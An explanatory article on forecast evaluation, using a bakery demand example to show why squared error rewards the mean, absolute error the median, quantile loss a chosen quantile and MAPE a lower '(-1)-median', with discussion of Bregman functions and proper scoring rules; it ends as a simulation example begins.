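# Why minimising squared error gives a mean forecast, and how proper scoring rules reward full predictive distributions

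## Point forecasts and predictive distributions

A forecast is a statement about a quantity that nobody can observe yet, such as tomorrow's temperature, next month's sales or the final cost of an open insurance claim. The two main forms are the point forecast, which is a single number, and the predictive distribution, which gives a probability to every range of possible outcomes, including unusually high or low values.

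To judge a forecast, people compute a penalty from the forecast and the outcome. Statisticians call this penalty a scoring function for point forecasts and a scoring rule for predictive distributions. The usual scoring functions are the squared error, the absolute error and the absolute percentage error. The choice of penalty determines which forecast a well-informed person does best to issue. Under squared error, that forecast is the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes, however far the outcomes lie from it.

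### Tomorrow's demand for a cake

A bakery sells one kind of cake and wants to know how many cakes customers will ask for tomorrow. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose demand can take only five values. On most days it is between 6 and 12. On one day in ten, a nearby office places a bulk order and demand jumps to 24.

| Cakes demanded | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
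| Probability of this many or fewer | 20% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% |

The middle row is a predictive distribution. Calling demand random here means only that the baker's information leaves several outcomes possible. The bottom row is the cumulative distribution function, or CDF. For each threshold $x$, it gives the probability that the outcome $Y$ is at or below $x$, $F(x) = P(Y \le x)$. The two rows hold the same information, since each probability in the middle row is the amount by which the CDF rises at that outcome.

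A functional is a summary of a distribution. The mean weights each outcome by its probability:

$$0.2 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 12 + 0.1 \times 24 = 10.$$

The median is the value at which the CDF first reaches 50%, here 8. The mean is higher because the rare bulk order raises the average but barely changes the median. Quantiles extend the median to other levels. The 90% quantile is 12, so a baker who makes 12 cakes will run short on one day in ten. The standard deviation measures how widely the outcomes scatter. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, here $\sqrt{24.8}$, or about 5 cakes.

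When demand runs into the hundreds, listing every value becomes clumsy, so forecasters use a smooth curve, called a probability density, in which areas represent probabilities. *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of a demand-forecasting textbook, gives the example of a product whose demand is assumed to be normally distributed with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 20. Demand then has a 38.3% chance of falling between 490 and 510. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, 460.8 and 539.2, bound a 95% prediction interval. The normal curve is symmetric, so its mean and median are equal, unlike those in the cake example.

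All these probabilities depend on what the forecaster knows. Suppose the office manager phones to say that there will be no bulk order tomorrow. The baker removes the 24 and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.9 so that they add up to one again. The median stays at 8, but the mean falls from 10 to about 8.4 and the standard deviation from 5 to about 1.8. Each distribution is right given the information it is based on, and statisticians call it conditional on that information. The conditional mean is the average outcome given what the forecaster knows. *The statistical forecasting perspective*, a section of another forecasting textbook, uses the notation $y_t \mid \mathcal{I}$, where $\mathcal{I}$ stands for everything observed so far.

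In machine learning, the information usually comes as features, the recorded facts that a model takes as input. In *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide for actuaries, Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022) use records of 82,017 injury claims by workers, with features such as age, weekly pay and the delay in reporting the accident. They stress that such features cannot be expected to determine a claim's cost completely. Two workers with identical features can have claims that cost the insurer very different sums. The most informative prediction is therefore the whole conditional distribution, and a point prediction is a chosen functional of it.

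### Four error measures on the same five days

Write $x_i$ for the forecast on day $i$, $y_i$ for the outcome and $n$ for the number of days. The mean squared error (MSE), its square root (RMSE), the mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) are

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}},$$

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i - y_i|, \qquad \text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|x_i - y_i|}{y_i}.$$

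Suppose the baker knows nothing special about any day of the coming week and forecasts 10 cakes, the mean, every time.

| Day | Forecast | Demand | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 25.0% |
| Tuesday | 10 | 6 | 16 | 4 | 66.7% |
| Wednesday | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Thursday | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 25.0% |
| Friday | 10 | 24 | 196 | 14 | 58.3% |
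| Average | | | 44 | 4.4 | 35.0% |

The MSE is 44 squared cakes, and its square root, the RMSE, is about 6.6 cakes. The MAE is 4.4 cakes and the MAPE is 35%. Friday's bulk order accounts for 196 of the total squared error of 220, or nearly nine tenths, but less than two thirds of the absolute error. Tuesday's miss of 4 cakes adds more to the MAPE than Friday's miss of 14, because the formula divides each miss by that day's demand, which was 6 on Tuesday and 24 on Friday.

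Dividing by demand also makes MAPE attractive, because it puts errors for different products on a common scale. *Error measures*, a later chapter of the textbook with the 500-unit product, gives the example of an MAE of 15, which is excellent for a product that sells about 2,000 units and poor for one that sells 30. However, MAPE is undefined whenever demand is zero.

Now let a rival forecast 8 cakes every day. The rival's MSE is 52.8 and the RMSE about 7.3, both worse than the baker's. But the rival's MAE is 4.0 and the MAPE 24%, both better. The five days are the same and so are the outcomes; the winner depends on the measure. (MSE and RMSE can never disagree about a winner when each is computed over the same cases, because taking a square root preserves the order.)

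### Fitting, ranking and expected loss

Forecasters use error measures both to fit models and to rank forecasts. In fitting, a computer adjusts a model's parameters to make the average penalty on past data as small as it can. The baker's model might predict a number of cakes from the day of the week and the weather, with parameters that determine how much a rainy Monday lowers that number. In ranking, someone compares the average penalties of finished forecasts, as with the baker and the rival. Fissler and colleagues follow the common practice of calling the measure a loss function in fitting and a scoring function in ranking, though the formula may be identical.

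A model is fitted to the days in its training set, so its average penalty on those days is usually lower than on new ones. Fissler and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models on an independent test set.

The loss used to fit a model also affects how well it scores under a given evaluation measure. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2025), in *Loss functions arising from the index of agreement*, describe two models of an outcome with an asymmetric distribution, one fitted with absolute error and the other with squared error. The first scores better when the evaluation uses absolute error and worse when it uses squared error, so they recommend announcing the evaluation measure beforehand. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) repeats a related argument by the forecasting researcher Stephan Kolassa, that it makes little sense to fit a model with mean squared error if it will be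 evaluated with mean absolute error.

Behind both jobs stands a quantity that nobody can compute in practice, the expected loss. It is the penalty averaged over every possible outcome, each weighted by its probability. For a forecast $x$ and a scoring function $S$,

$$\mathbb{E}[S(x, Y)] = \sum_{y} P(Y = y)\, S(x, y),$$

with an integral in place of the sum for a smooth density. In the cake example we invented the probabilities, so the calculation is open to us. The expected squared error of forecasting 10 is

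$$0.2 \times 16 + 0.4 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 196 = 24.8.$$

The average over the five days was 44 because one of them happened to include a bulk order, while the distribution has a bulk order on only one day in ten, on average. Over many such days, the average would settle near 24.8.

| Expected loss | Forecast 10 | Forecast 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 24.8 | 28.8 |
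| Absolute error | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Percentage error | 30.8% | 20.7% |

The result is still split, so one unusual week did not cause it. For real products the true probabilities are unknown, so the expected loss must be estimated by averaging over a sample. Fitting uses the average over past days, and ranking uses the average over test days. Both estimates have sampling error, so a model fitted to a different stretch of sales records would differ slightly, and a narrow win on a short test is weak evidence of a better forecast.

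### Why single numbers persist

A predictive distribution holds much more information than any single summary of it, but forecasters still issue single numbers. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, attributes this to decision making, market mechanisms, reporting requirements, communication and tradition. Some of these are good reasons, since a container has to leave with a definite volume in it and a budget line has room for only one figure.

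The argument from decisions is weaker than it looks, though, because the best number for a decision often differs from the number a forecaster would report. *Choice under uncertainty* gives the example of a baker who expects demand for 500 bagels, with a standard deviation of 80. A bagel costs 10 cents to make and sells for $1.50, so each unsold bagel loses 10 cents and each missing one loses $1.40 of profit. The baker should cover demand with probability $1.40/(1.40 + 0.10)$, about 93%, which under a normal curve means baking about 618. Baking the point forecast of 500 would leave customers short on half of all days. The 618 is a quantile, which the baker could not find without some idea of the distribution.

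According to the same chapter, however, most firms work with point forecasts, and people given no measure of uncertainty tend to underestimate it and hold too little spare stock. Newer tools have only partly changed this. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) surveyed time-series foundation models, which are large models pretrained on many series and then applied to new ones. Two thirds of them produced either point forecasts or a separate distribution of a preset shape for each future step. Few produced sampled paths across all future steps.

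Habits in measuring error have been just as durable, and they differ by trade. Gneiting went through the 2008 volumes of twelve journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology and counted the papers that summarised forecast performance by an average score. The counts add up to 208 papers, of which 177 used squared error, 51 absolute error and 17 percentage error; some used more than one. Business was another world. Gneiting also collected four surveys of forecasting in firms and other organisations, with these shares of respondents using each measure:

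| Survey published in | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 27% | 19% | 9% |
| 1995 | 10% | 25% | 52% |
| 2006 | 6% | 20% | 45% |
| 2007 | 9% | 36% | 44% |

Different teams ran these surveys, so part of the jump between 1982 and 1995 may reflect whom they asked. From 1995 on, percentage error ranked first in each survey. Gneiting guesses that this is because businesses mostly forecast demand, sales and costs, none of which can be negative. The preference continued after these surveys. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error Has Served Its Duty and Should Now Retire*, by the software vendor Blue Yonder, cites a 2018 survey by the research firm Gartner in which MAPE was the most popular metric in sales and operations planning. In the summer of 2026, *Beyond Forecast Accuracy* (Qu, 2026) was still explaining to demand planners that the same MAPE can have very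 different implications for different businesses.

Machine-learning papers customarily use a mix of error measures. *MSAR* (2026), which presents a new forecasting model, follows what it calls standard practice by using MAE, MAPE and RMSE on short-range benchmarks and MSE and MAE on long-range ones. The same forecasts have to do well on every measure used. Yet *Expectations vs. Realities* (2026) finds that multi-step forecasts are mostly evaluated as if the conditional mean were the only target.

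"The forecast" can mean different things. *Choice under uncertainty* describes a point forecast as the most likely outcome, while *The statistical forecasting perspective* usually means the average and occasionally the median. All three are equal for a bell curve, but for the cakes the most likely outcome and the median are 8 and the mean is 10. Gneiting quotes Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who complained in 2009 that people ask forecasters for their "best prediction" without defining "best", so some may report means and others medians or quantiles. Gneiting recommends either naming the functional wanted, such as the mean or median, or disclosing the scoring function in advance so that forecasters can work out which number has the lowest expected loss and report it.

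## Why squared error leads to the mean

The number that minimises expected squared error is always the mean of the predictive distribution. A few lines of algebra prove this and show how much loss remains even with the best forecast.

### Splitting the squared error

Let $m = \mathbb{E}[Y]$ be the mean of the outcome $Y$, and let $x$ be any forecast. The miss consists of the distance from the mean to the outcome plus the distance from the forecast to the mean:

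$$Y - x = (Y - m) + (m - x).$$

Squaring both sides gives

$$(Y - x)^2 = (Y - m)^2 + 2(m - x)(Y - m) + (m - x)^2.$$

Now average over all possible outcomes. The distance $m - x$ is a fixed number, so the middle term averages to $2(m - x)$ times the average of $Y - m$. That average is zero, because outcomes above the mean exactly balance outcomes below it. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - x)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (m - x)^2.$$

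The variance does not depend on the forecast $x$, so a forecaster can influence only $(m - x)^2$, which is zero when $x = m$ and positive otherwise. The mean is therefore the single best forecast, and its expected loss equals the variance.

In the cake example, the mean is 10 and the variance is 24.8. A forecast of 8 has an expected squared error of $24.8 + 2^2 = 28.8$, which matches the sum over all five outcomes. A forecast of 12 has the same expected squared error.

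The variance also makes an MSE hard to interpret on its own. A bakery with steady customers might reach an MSE of 3 with a careless forecast, while our baker cannot get below 24.8 without new information. Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, prove more generally that when series differ much more in noise than in forecast quality, ranking them by MSE is nearly the same as ranking them by noise.

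### An average that never occurs

Suppose a customer will order either 10 cakes or none, and both are equally likely. The mean is 5 and the variance is 25.

| Forecast | Squared error if the order is 0 | Squared error if the order is 10 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The forecast of 5 is always wrong, since nobody orders five cakes, but it has half the expected loss of a forecast that is exactly right half of the time. Under squaring, one miss of 10 counts as much as four misses of 5, so missing by 5 every time gives a lower expected loss than missing by 10 half of the time.

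Tossing a coin to choose between 0 and 10 does not help either. Half the guesses are right and half miss by 10, so the average squared error is 50, twice the variance. For any true distribution with a finite variance, a forecast drawn at random from it also has an expected squared error of twice the variance, because the draw and the outcome each scatter around the mean.

A program that places a robot's hand at a given point must find suitable joint angles, and often more than one set works. Bishop (1994) warned in *Mixture Density Networks* that a neural network trained by least squares returns the average of these sets, which may not put the hand at that point.

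Most real distributions are less extreme, but the mean can still describe a typical case poorly. *Conditional Expectation and Projection*, a chapter of an econometrics textbook, uses a 2009 survey of American workers in which the mean wage was $23.90 an hour, the median was $19.23, and 64% of workers earned less than the mean.

### What a trained model learns

A forecasting model issues a different number for each set of inputs. Write $X$ for the inputs, $f(X)$ for the model's forecast and $m(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ for the conditional mean. The split works as before:

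$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - f(X))^2] = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)] + \mathbb{E}[(m(X) - f(X))^2].$$

The middle term again vanishes. For any fixed value of $X$, $m(X) - f(X)$ is constant and $Y - m(X)$ averages to zero, so their product averages to zero. Because this holds for every value of $X$, the product also averages to zero overall.

The choice of model affects expected squared error only through the model's distance from the conditional mean, $m(X)$. A model that can take any shape therefore minimises the error by matching $m(X)$ everywhere. In the wage data, the best prediction from a worker's sex alone is the group average, $26.80 for men and $20.00 for women.

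Training with squared error leads to the average, even though no step explicitly computes it. Suppose two past days had the same weekday and weather, with demands of 8 and 12. During fitting, each outcome pulls the forecast towards it in proportion to the distance, because the slope of a squared error is twice the miss. The pulls balance at 10. With many outcomes, they balance at the average, whatever the shape of the distribution. Bishop stresses that least squares does not require normally distributed outcomes, although squared error corresponds to the logarithmic score of a normal distribution with a fixed spread.

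The argument depends on the forecast using only $X$. Wan and colleagues point out that a forecast with outside information could correlate with the part of the outcome that $X$ leaves unexplained, and the middle term would then be nonzero, with either sign. A demand model that accidentally receives tomorrow's receipts as an input can therefore have an MSE below the average conditional variance. An MSE that looks too low for the problem is a reason to check for such a leak.

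Squared error is less dominant in training than it once was. Wan and colleagues report that four of fifteen time-series foundation models with a disclosed forecasting loss use squared error or something close to it. Most of the others fit quantiles or a whole distribution.

### When the result holds

The mean is the unique minimiser of expected squared error only if the variance is finite. *The Mathematics of Modeling the Future* (2026) therefore states the theorem for outcomes whose square has a finite average. For example, a quantity that exceeds any level $y \geq 1$ with probability $y^{-1.5}$, a crude model of very large insurance losses, has a mean of 3 but infinite variance. Every forecast then has infinite expected squared error, so the mean scores no better than any other forecast. In Gneiting's terminology, squared error is then consistent for the mean but not strictly consistent.

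Two forecasts of the same outcome can still be compared, because the $Y^2$ terms cancel in the difference between their squared errors. This difference has a finite average, which favours the forecast nearer the mean. In a real sample, though, a single very large loss can determine which forecast scores better.

A real model also needs enough flexibility and data. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) separates the expected error at each forecast horizon into three parts. The noise is the conditional variance, which usually grows with the horizon. The squared bias measures how far the model's forecasts, averaged over many possible training sets, lie from the conditional mean. The estimation variance measures how much the forecasts change from one training set to another. A straight line fitted to ice-cream sales by month has a large bias, because sales rise and then fall. A very flexible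 model fitted to twenty days of sales has a large estimation variance, because it reproduces the random variation in those days.

More flexibility therefore helps only while the conditional mean has some shape left to learn. *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series* (Andreoletti, 2026) studies a case where there is almost none. A standard assumption in finance is that the expected future price, given everything known today, equals today's price. The conditional mean of the future path is then a flat line, which a simple linear model can already represent. On high-frequency euro-dollar exchange rates, PatchTST, a transformer-based neural network, had larger errors than a linear benchmark on a large majority of the forecasting windows, and its extra flexibility mostly reproduced noise.

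Andreoletti argues that successful training should produce flat price forecasts, which researchers had often treated as a defect that a better architecture or more data would fix. The proof assumes that the model can represent the conditional mean and that, as the data grow, the average loss on past data approaches the expected loss for all the model's possible settings at once. Neither assumption is guaranteed for a large network, but if either failed, the forecasts would have added error around the flat line, with the conditional mean as the target still.

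### Where the square root goes

RMSE ranks forecasts in the same order as MSE, so the same forecast minimises both. This holds only if the root is taken after averaging all the squared errors together.

Taking the square root of each squared error before averaging gives the mean absolute error, because the root of $(Y - x)^2$ is $|Y - x|$. The median, rather than the mean, minimises this measure, which is why the forecast of 8 had a lower mean absolute error than the forecast of 10.

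A common piece of training code falls between these two extremes. It splits the past cases into small batches, computes an RMSE for each batch and averages the results. This average is the mean absolute error when each batch has one case, and is close to the RMSE over all cases when the batches are very large. With two days per batch, the best constant forecast for the cakes falls below the mean of 10. Anyone who wants the conditional mean should minimise the squared error itself and take the root only for reporting.

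### Bregman functions

Squared error is one of many penalties with the mean as their best forecast. In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage identified all of them, under mild smoothness conditions. Each of them comes from a convex function $\phi$, meaning a curve that never bends downwards. With $\phi'$ for the slope of the curve, the penalty is

$$S(x, y) = \phi(y) - \bigl[\phi(x) + \phi'(x)(y - x)\bigr].$$

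All penalties of this kind, which statisticians call Bregman functions, are consistent for the mean, and no others are. The penalty is the vertical gap, measured at the outcome $y$, between the curve $\phi$ and its tangent line at the forecast $x$. A convex curve never falls below its tangent, so the gap is never negative, and it is zero when the forecast equals the outcome.

The mean comes out as the best forecast because the outcome enters the tangent line only through $y - x$, whose average is $m - x$. Averaging the formula and subtracting the expected loss of the forecast $m$ gives

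$$\mathbb{E}[S(x, Y)] - \mathbb{E}[S(m, Y)] = \phi(m) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(m - x) = S(x, m).$$

The extra loss from forecasting $x$ is the penalty that $x$ would incur if the outcome were $m$. It is never negative, and if the curve has no straight stretches, it is zero only at $x = m$. For $\phi(y) = y^2$, the penalty is the squared error, so the extra loss is $(m - x)^2$.

For a positive quantity, taking $\phi(y) = -\log y$ gives a very different-looking penalty, which specialists in financial volatility call QLIKE:

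$$S(x, y) = \frac{y}{x} - \log\frac{y}{x} - 1.$$

QLIKE depends on the ratio of outcome to forecast, so a miss of 2 on a forecast of 10 counts the same as a miss of 200 on a forecast of 1,000. On the cake distribution, the two penalties compare as follows.

| Expected loss | Forecast 8 | Forecast 10 | Forecast 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 28.8 | 24.8 | 28.8 |
| QLIKE | 0.113 | 0.086 | 0.101 |

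Squared error and QLIKE both have their minimum at 10. Squared error penalises forecasts of 8 and 12 equally, while QLIKE penalises the low one more. This asymmetry is normal for Bregman functions. According to Gneiting, Savage showed that squared error is the only symmetric one, apart from multiplication by a constant.

The choice within the family therefore matters in practice, because forecasts are always imperfect. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, note that the ranking of two predictors generally depends on which Bregman function the evaluator picks. One predictor is safely better only if it scores better under all of them. The choice can also affect a model fitted to limited data. But every choice targets the conditional mean, so a team that replaces squared error with QLIKE to learn about rare bulk orders will get another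 estimate of that mean.

Weights that depend only on the inputs, such as double weight for Saturdays, leave the conditional mean as the best forecast, but weights that depend on the outcome change it. If the baker multiplies each day's squared error by that day's demand, the best forecast becomes $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]/\mathbb{E}[Y]$, which for the cakes is $124.8/10$, or about 12.5. Like this weighted error, absolute and percentage errors are outside the Bregman family and lead to functionals other than the mean.

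Forecasting a full predictive distribution requires a penalty on the distribution itself. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) describe strictly proper scoring rules as playing the same role for conditional distributions that squared error plays for the conditional mean.

### Why mean forecasts vary less than outcomes

People sometimes collect a model's past forecasts, draw a histogram and read it as the range of things that could happen. With mean forecasts, this gives too narrow a range. The reason follows from the split for models with inputs. Let the forecast ignore $X$ and always equal the overall mean $m$. The expected squared error is then the total variance of $Y$, and the formula becomes

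$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)].$$

By the law of total variance, the variance of the outcomes equals the variance of the conditional means plus the average variance that remains once $X$ is known. A perfect mean forecast reproduces only the variance of the conditional means.

Suppose the office now phones the baker every evening to say whether it will place its bulk order. On nine days in ten it says no, and the conditional mean of demand is about 8.4. On the other one in ten it says yes, and demand will be 24.

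| What the baker knows in advance | Forecasts | Variance of forecasts | Average variance left over | Variance of demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the day | Always 10 | 0 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Whether the office will order | 8.4 or 24 | 21.8 | 3.0 | 24.8 |
| Every order | The exact demand | 24.8 | 0 | 24.8 |

The remaining variance is also the lowest MSE the baker can expect, so the phone call cuts that minimum from 24.8 to 3.0. How much loss is unavoidable therefore depends on what the forecaster knows. Even with the call, a histogram of the baker's forecasts misrepresents daily demand, because no forecast is below 8.4, while customers ask for 8 cakes or fewer on 60% of days.

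The gap is widest for extremes. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) works out the case where everything is normally distributed. If the forecasts have variance $\sigma_1^2$ and the leftover variance is $\sigma_2^2$, the outcomes have variance $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2$. For temperatures with $\sigma_1 = 4$ and $\sigma_2 = 3$ degrees, the outcomes have a standard deviation of 5. The temperature is then more than 10 degrees above average on 2.3% of days, but a perfect mean forecast is that high on only 0.6%. The same effect appears as smoothing in machine-learned weather maps.

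*Expectations vs. Realities* uses the law to show that if the inputs leave any variance unexplained, no forecast that is a fixed function of them can both minimise MSE and have the same distribution as the outcomes. This is because the MSE-minimising forecast is the conditional mean, which varies less than the outcomes do. To see how quickly the conflict grows, Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho simulated 1,000 futures from each starting point of a noisy artificial system. In one run, the unexplained share of the variance was 5% at 20 steps ahead, 57% at 100 steps and 87% at 200. On nine real benchmarks, they found that accepting an MSE up to 5% higher often brought the histogram of forecasts much closer to that of the outcomes, with a median improvement of 17.3%.

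A matching histogram is a weak standard, however. If the baker issued last year's sales figures in random order as forecasts, the histogram would be nearly perfect but the forecasts would be useless. The researchers acknowledge that this is the weakest kind of realism worth measuring. They advise keeping MSE as the main constraint and using the histogram to choose among models with nearly equal MSE.

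The shrinkage can be extreme for stock returns. The standard deviation of a perfect conditional mean forecast equals that of the outcomes multiplied by the square root of the predictable share of the variance. If 1% of the variance is predictable, the forecasts have a tenth of the outcomes' standard deviation. Wan and colleagues trained a small transformer with squared error on hourly data for 1,000 American stocks. Across stocks, the spread of its forecasts of the next hour's return was only 2.7% of the spread of the actual returns. When the same network forecast changes in trading volume, which are easier to predict, the spread of its forecasts was 39.1% of the spread of the actual changes.

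Some of the flatness in the return forecasts was avoidable. From the correlation between forecasts and returns, Wan and colleagues estimate that the network's forecasts should have been about 1.7 times larger. Forecasting the median can also give flat forecasts, because the median equals the mean when outcomes are symmetric around their centre. A predictive distribution for the same stock, however, could be centred near zero and still be as wide as the returns themselves.

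## What absolute, percentage and quantile errors ask for

The forecast that minimises expected error depends on the error measure. It is the mean for squared error and the other Bregman functions, the median for absolute error, and the evaluator's chosen quantile for quantile loss. For absolute percentage error, it is an unfamiliar summary that often lies well below both the mean and the median.

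### Absolute error and the median

Suppose the baker raises a forecast $x$ by a small amount $h$. Every outcome above the forecast is now closer by $h$, and every outcome at or below it is further away by $h$. The expected absolute error therefore changes by

$$h\,\bigl[P(Y \le x) - P(Y > x)\bigr] = h\,\bigl[2F(x) - 1\bigr].$$

Raising the forecast lowers the expected absolute error as long as less than half of the probability lies at or below the forecast, so the best forecast is the median. For the cakes, 60% of the probability lies at or below 8, so each cake added to a forecast of 8 raises the expected error by 0.2. The expected error is 2.8 at a forecast of 8 and 3.2 at the mean forecast of 10.

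The median depends only on how many outcomes fall on each side of it. If the office's bulk order were 240 cakes instead of 24, the mean would jump from 10 to 31.6 and the median would stay at 8. The median is therefore robust to a typing error in the sales records, but it also doesn't reflect the size of a real bulk order.

A distribution can have more than one median. For the customer who is equally likely to order 10 cakes or none, every forecast from 0 to 10 has an expected absolute error of 5, but only a forecast of 5 minimises the expected squared error.

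When more than half of the outcomes are zero, the median is zero, so a forecast of zero minimises the expected absolute error. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found this problem with daily rainfall at American gauges, where about 73% of days are dry. They scored Chronos, a family of time-series foundation models, on the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which is the MAE of the median forecast divided by the average size of the day-to-day change in the past data. One Chronos model had a MASE of 0.6398, exactly what a forecast of no rain would get. Models of very different sizes had identical scores on at least 97% of the test windows.

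### Quantile loss

Absolute error charges the same for a unit too many as for a unit too few. Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, charges different rates. For a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$S_\alpha(x, y) = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)(x - y) & \text{if } x \ge y, \\ \alpha\,(y - x) & \text{if } x < y. \end{cases}$$

At $\alpha = 0.9$, each unit of under-forecasting adds nine times as much loss as each unit of over-forecasting. Raising the forecast $x$ by a small amount $h$ adds $(1-\alpha)h$ to the loss when the outcome is at or below $x$ and subtracts $\alpha h$ when it is above. The expected change is $h\,[F(x) - \alpha]$, so the best forecast is the point where the CDF reaches $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the loss is half the absolute error, and the best forecast is the median again.

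The bagel baker was already minimising a quantile loss, because the money lost on unsold and missing bagels is 1.50 dollars times the quantile loss at the 93% level. Scoring the baker's forecasts by that loss would therefore measure what bad forecasts cost. Adding up quantile losses over all levels gives the CRPS, a score for a whole predictive distribution.

Under mild conditions, the penalties that lead to the $\alpha$-quantile are exactly those obtained by replacing $x$ and $y$ in the formula above with $g(x)$ and $g(y)$, where $g$ is a function that never decreases. They correspond to the Bregman functions for the mean. Gneiting credits this result to Thomson in 1979 and Saerens in 2000. Taking the logarithm for $g$ and 0.5 for $\alpha$ gives half of $|\log(x/y)|$, a relative error whose best forecast is the median.

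This works because the median of log demand is the logarithm of the median demand, which is not generally true of the mean. A team that fits a model to log demand with squared error and then converts the forecasts back gets the geometric mean, about 9.2 for the cakes, when it may have wanted the mean of 10.

### Percentage error and the (−1)-median

The expected absolute percentage error of a forecast $x$ is

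$$\sum_y P(Y=y)\,\frac{|x-y|}{y} = \sum_y \frac{P(Y=y)}{y}\,|x-y|.$$

The right-hand side is an absolute error in which each outcome has the weight $P(Y=y)/y$ instead of its probability. Rescaling these weights to add up to one gives a new distribution that puts more probability on small outcomes, and the best forecast is its median. Gneiting calls this median the (−1)-median, because the reweighting multiplies the density by $y^{-1}$.

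| Cakes demanded | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Probability after reweighting | 29% | 43% | 17% | 7% | 4% |

The tilted distribution's cumulative probability still passes 50% at 8 cakes, so here the (−1)-median equals the median. With finer-grained demand, the (−1)-median would usually be lower. According to *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021), it never exceeds the median and is sometimes much lower.

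A low forecast is safer under percentage error because a forecast between zero and the outcome can miss by at most 100%, while a forecast above the outcome can miss by any percentage. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* explains that using MAPE to choose between methods has the same bias, systematically selecting those that predict too low.

*Using the Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (2015) points out that fitting a model by MAPE is the same as fitting a median with a weight of $1/|y|$ on each past case, so ordinary quantile-regression software can do it. These weights cause the tilt in training.

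The tilt matters more when outcomes come closer to zero. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* (2016) compares models fitted by MAPE and by MAE on simulated data. When outcomes can be positive or negative, the MAPE fit sits at or near zero, which guarantees an error of about 100%. When the same data are shifted further above zero, the two fits converge, because $1/y$ then hardly varies between outcomes. A national grid operator can therefore use MAPE to forecast electricity demand without much harm, but a shop can't do the same for slow-moving goods.

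### One distribution, three best forecasts

Stephan Kolassa's *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives an example in which demand follows a Gamma(2,1) distribution, which has density $y e^{-y}$ and a long right tail. Its mean is 2 and its median is about 1.678. The best forecast under percentage error is the median of the distribution obtained by dividing this density by $y$. That leaves $e^{-y}$, the exponential distribution, whose median is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. Demand exceeds this forecast 85% of the time.

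The expected losses can be worked out exactly:

| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (mean) | 2.00 | 1.08 | 127% |
| 1.678 (median) | 2.10 | 1.05 | 105% |
| 0.693 ((−1)-median) | 3.71 | 1.39 | 69% |
| 0 | 6.00 | 2.00 | 100% |

The mean's absolute error is only about 3% higher than the median's, so confusing the two makes little difference here. On percentage error, a forecast of zero beats both the true mean and the true median, even though it requires no knowledge of the product.

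Kolassa is mainly concerned with forecasts that have to add up. Retailers forecast each product in each shop and the total for the region, and usually want the parts to sum to the total. Suppose two products each have a Gamma(2,1) distribution.

| Measure | Sum of the two best forecasts | Best forecast of the total, independent products | Same, correlation about 0.78 | Same, correlation about −0.66 |
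|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Absolute error | 3.356 | 3.672 | 3.420 | 3.828 |
| Percentage error | 1.386 | 2.674 | 1.667 | 3.556 |

Only the means add up, because the mean of a sum equals the sum of the means. Medians do not, because a high value of one product often coincides with an ordinary value of the other, which makes the total less skewed than its parts and moves its median towards the mean. This effect weakens when the products rise and fall together, so the gaps in the table shrink. Kolassa argues that expecting forecasts tuned to MAPE to add up makes as little sense as expecting the 95% quantiles of separate shops to sum to the 95% quantile of the region. A firm that insists on forecasts that add up should judge them by squared error.

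### Three forecasters and a fourth

Gneiting used a simulation to show how badly a mismatched error measure can mislead. It generates a volatile asset value, $Y_t = Z_t^2$, where $Z_t$ is normal with mean zero and a variance $\sigma_t^2$ that changes from day to day. Each day's variance is 0.05 plus 0.2 times the previous day's asset value plus 0.75 times the previous day's variance.

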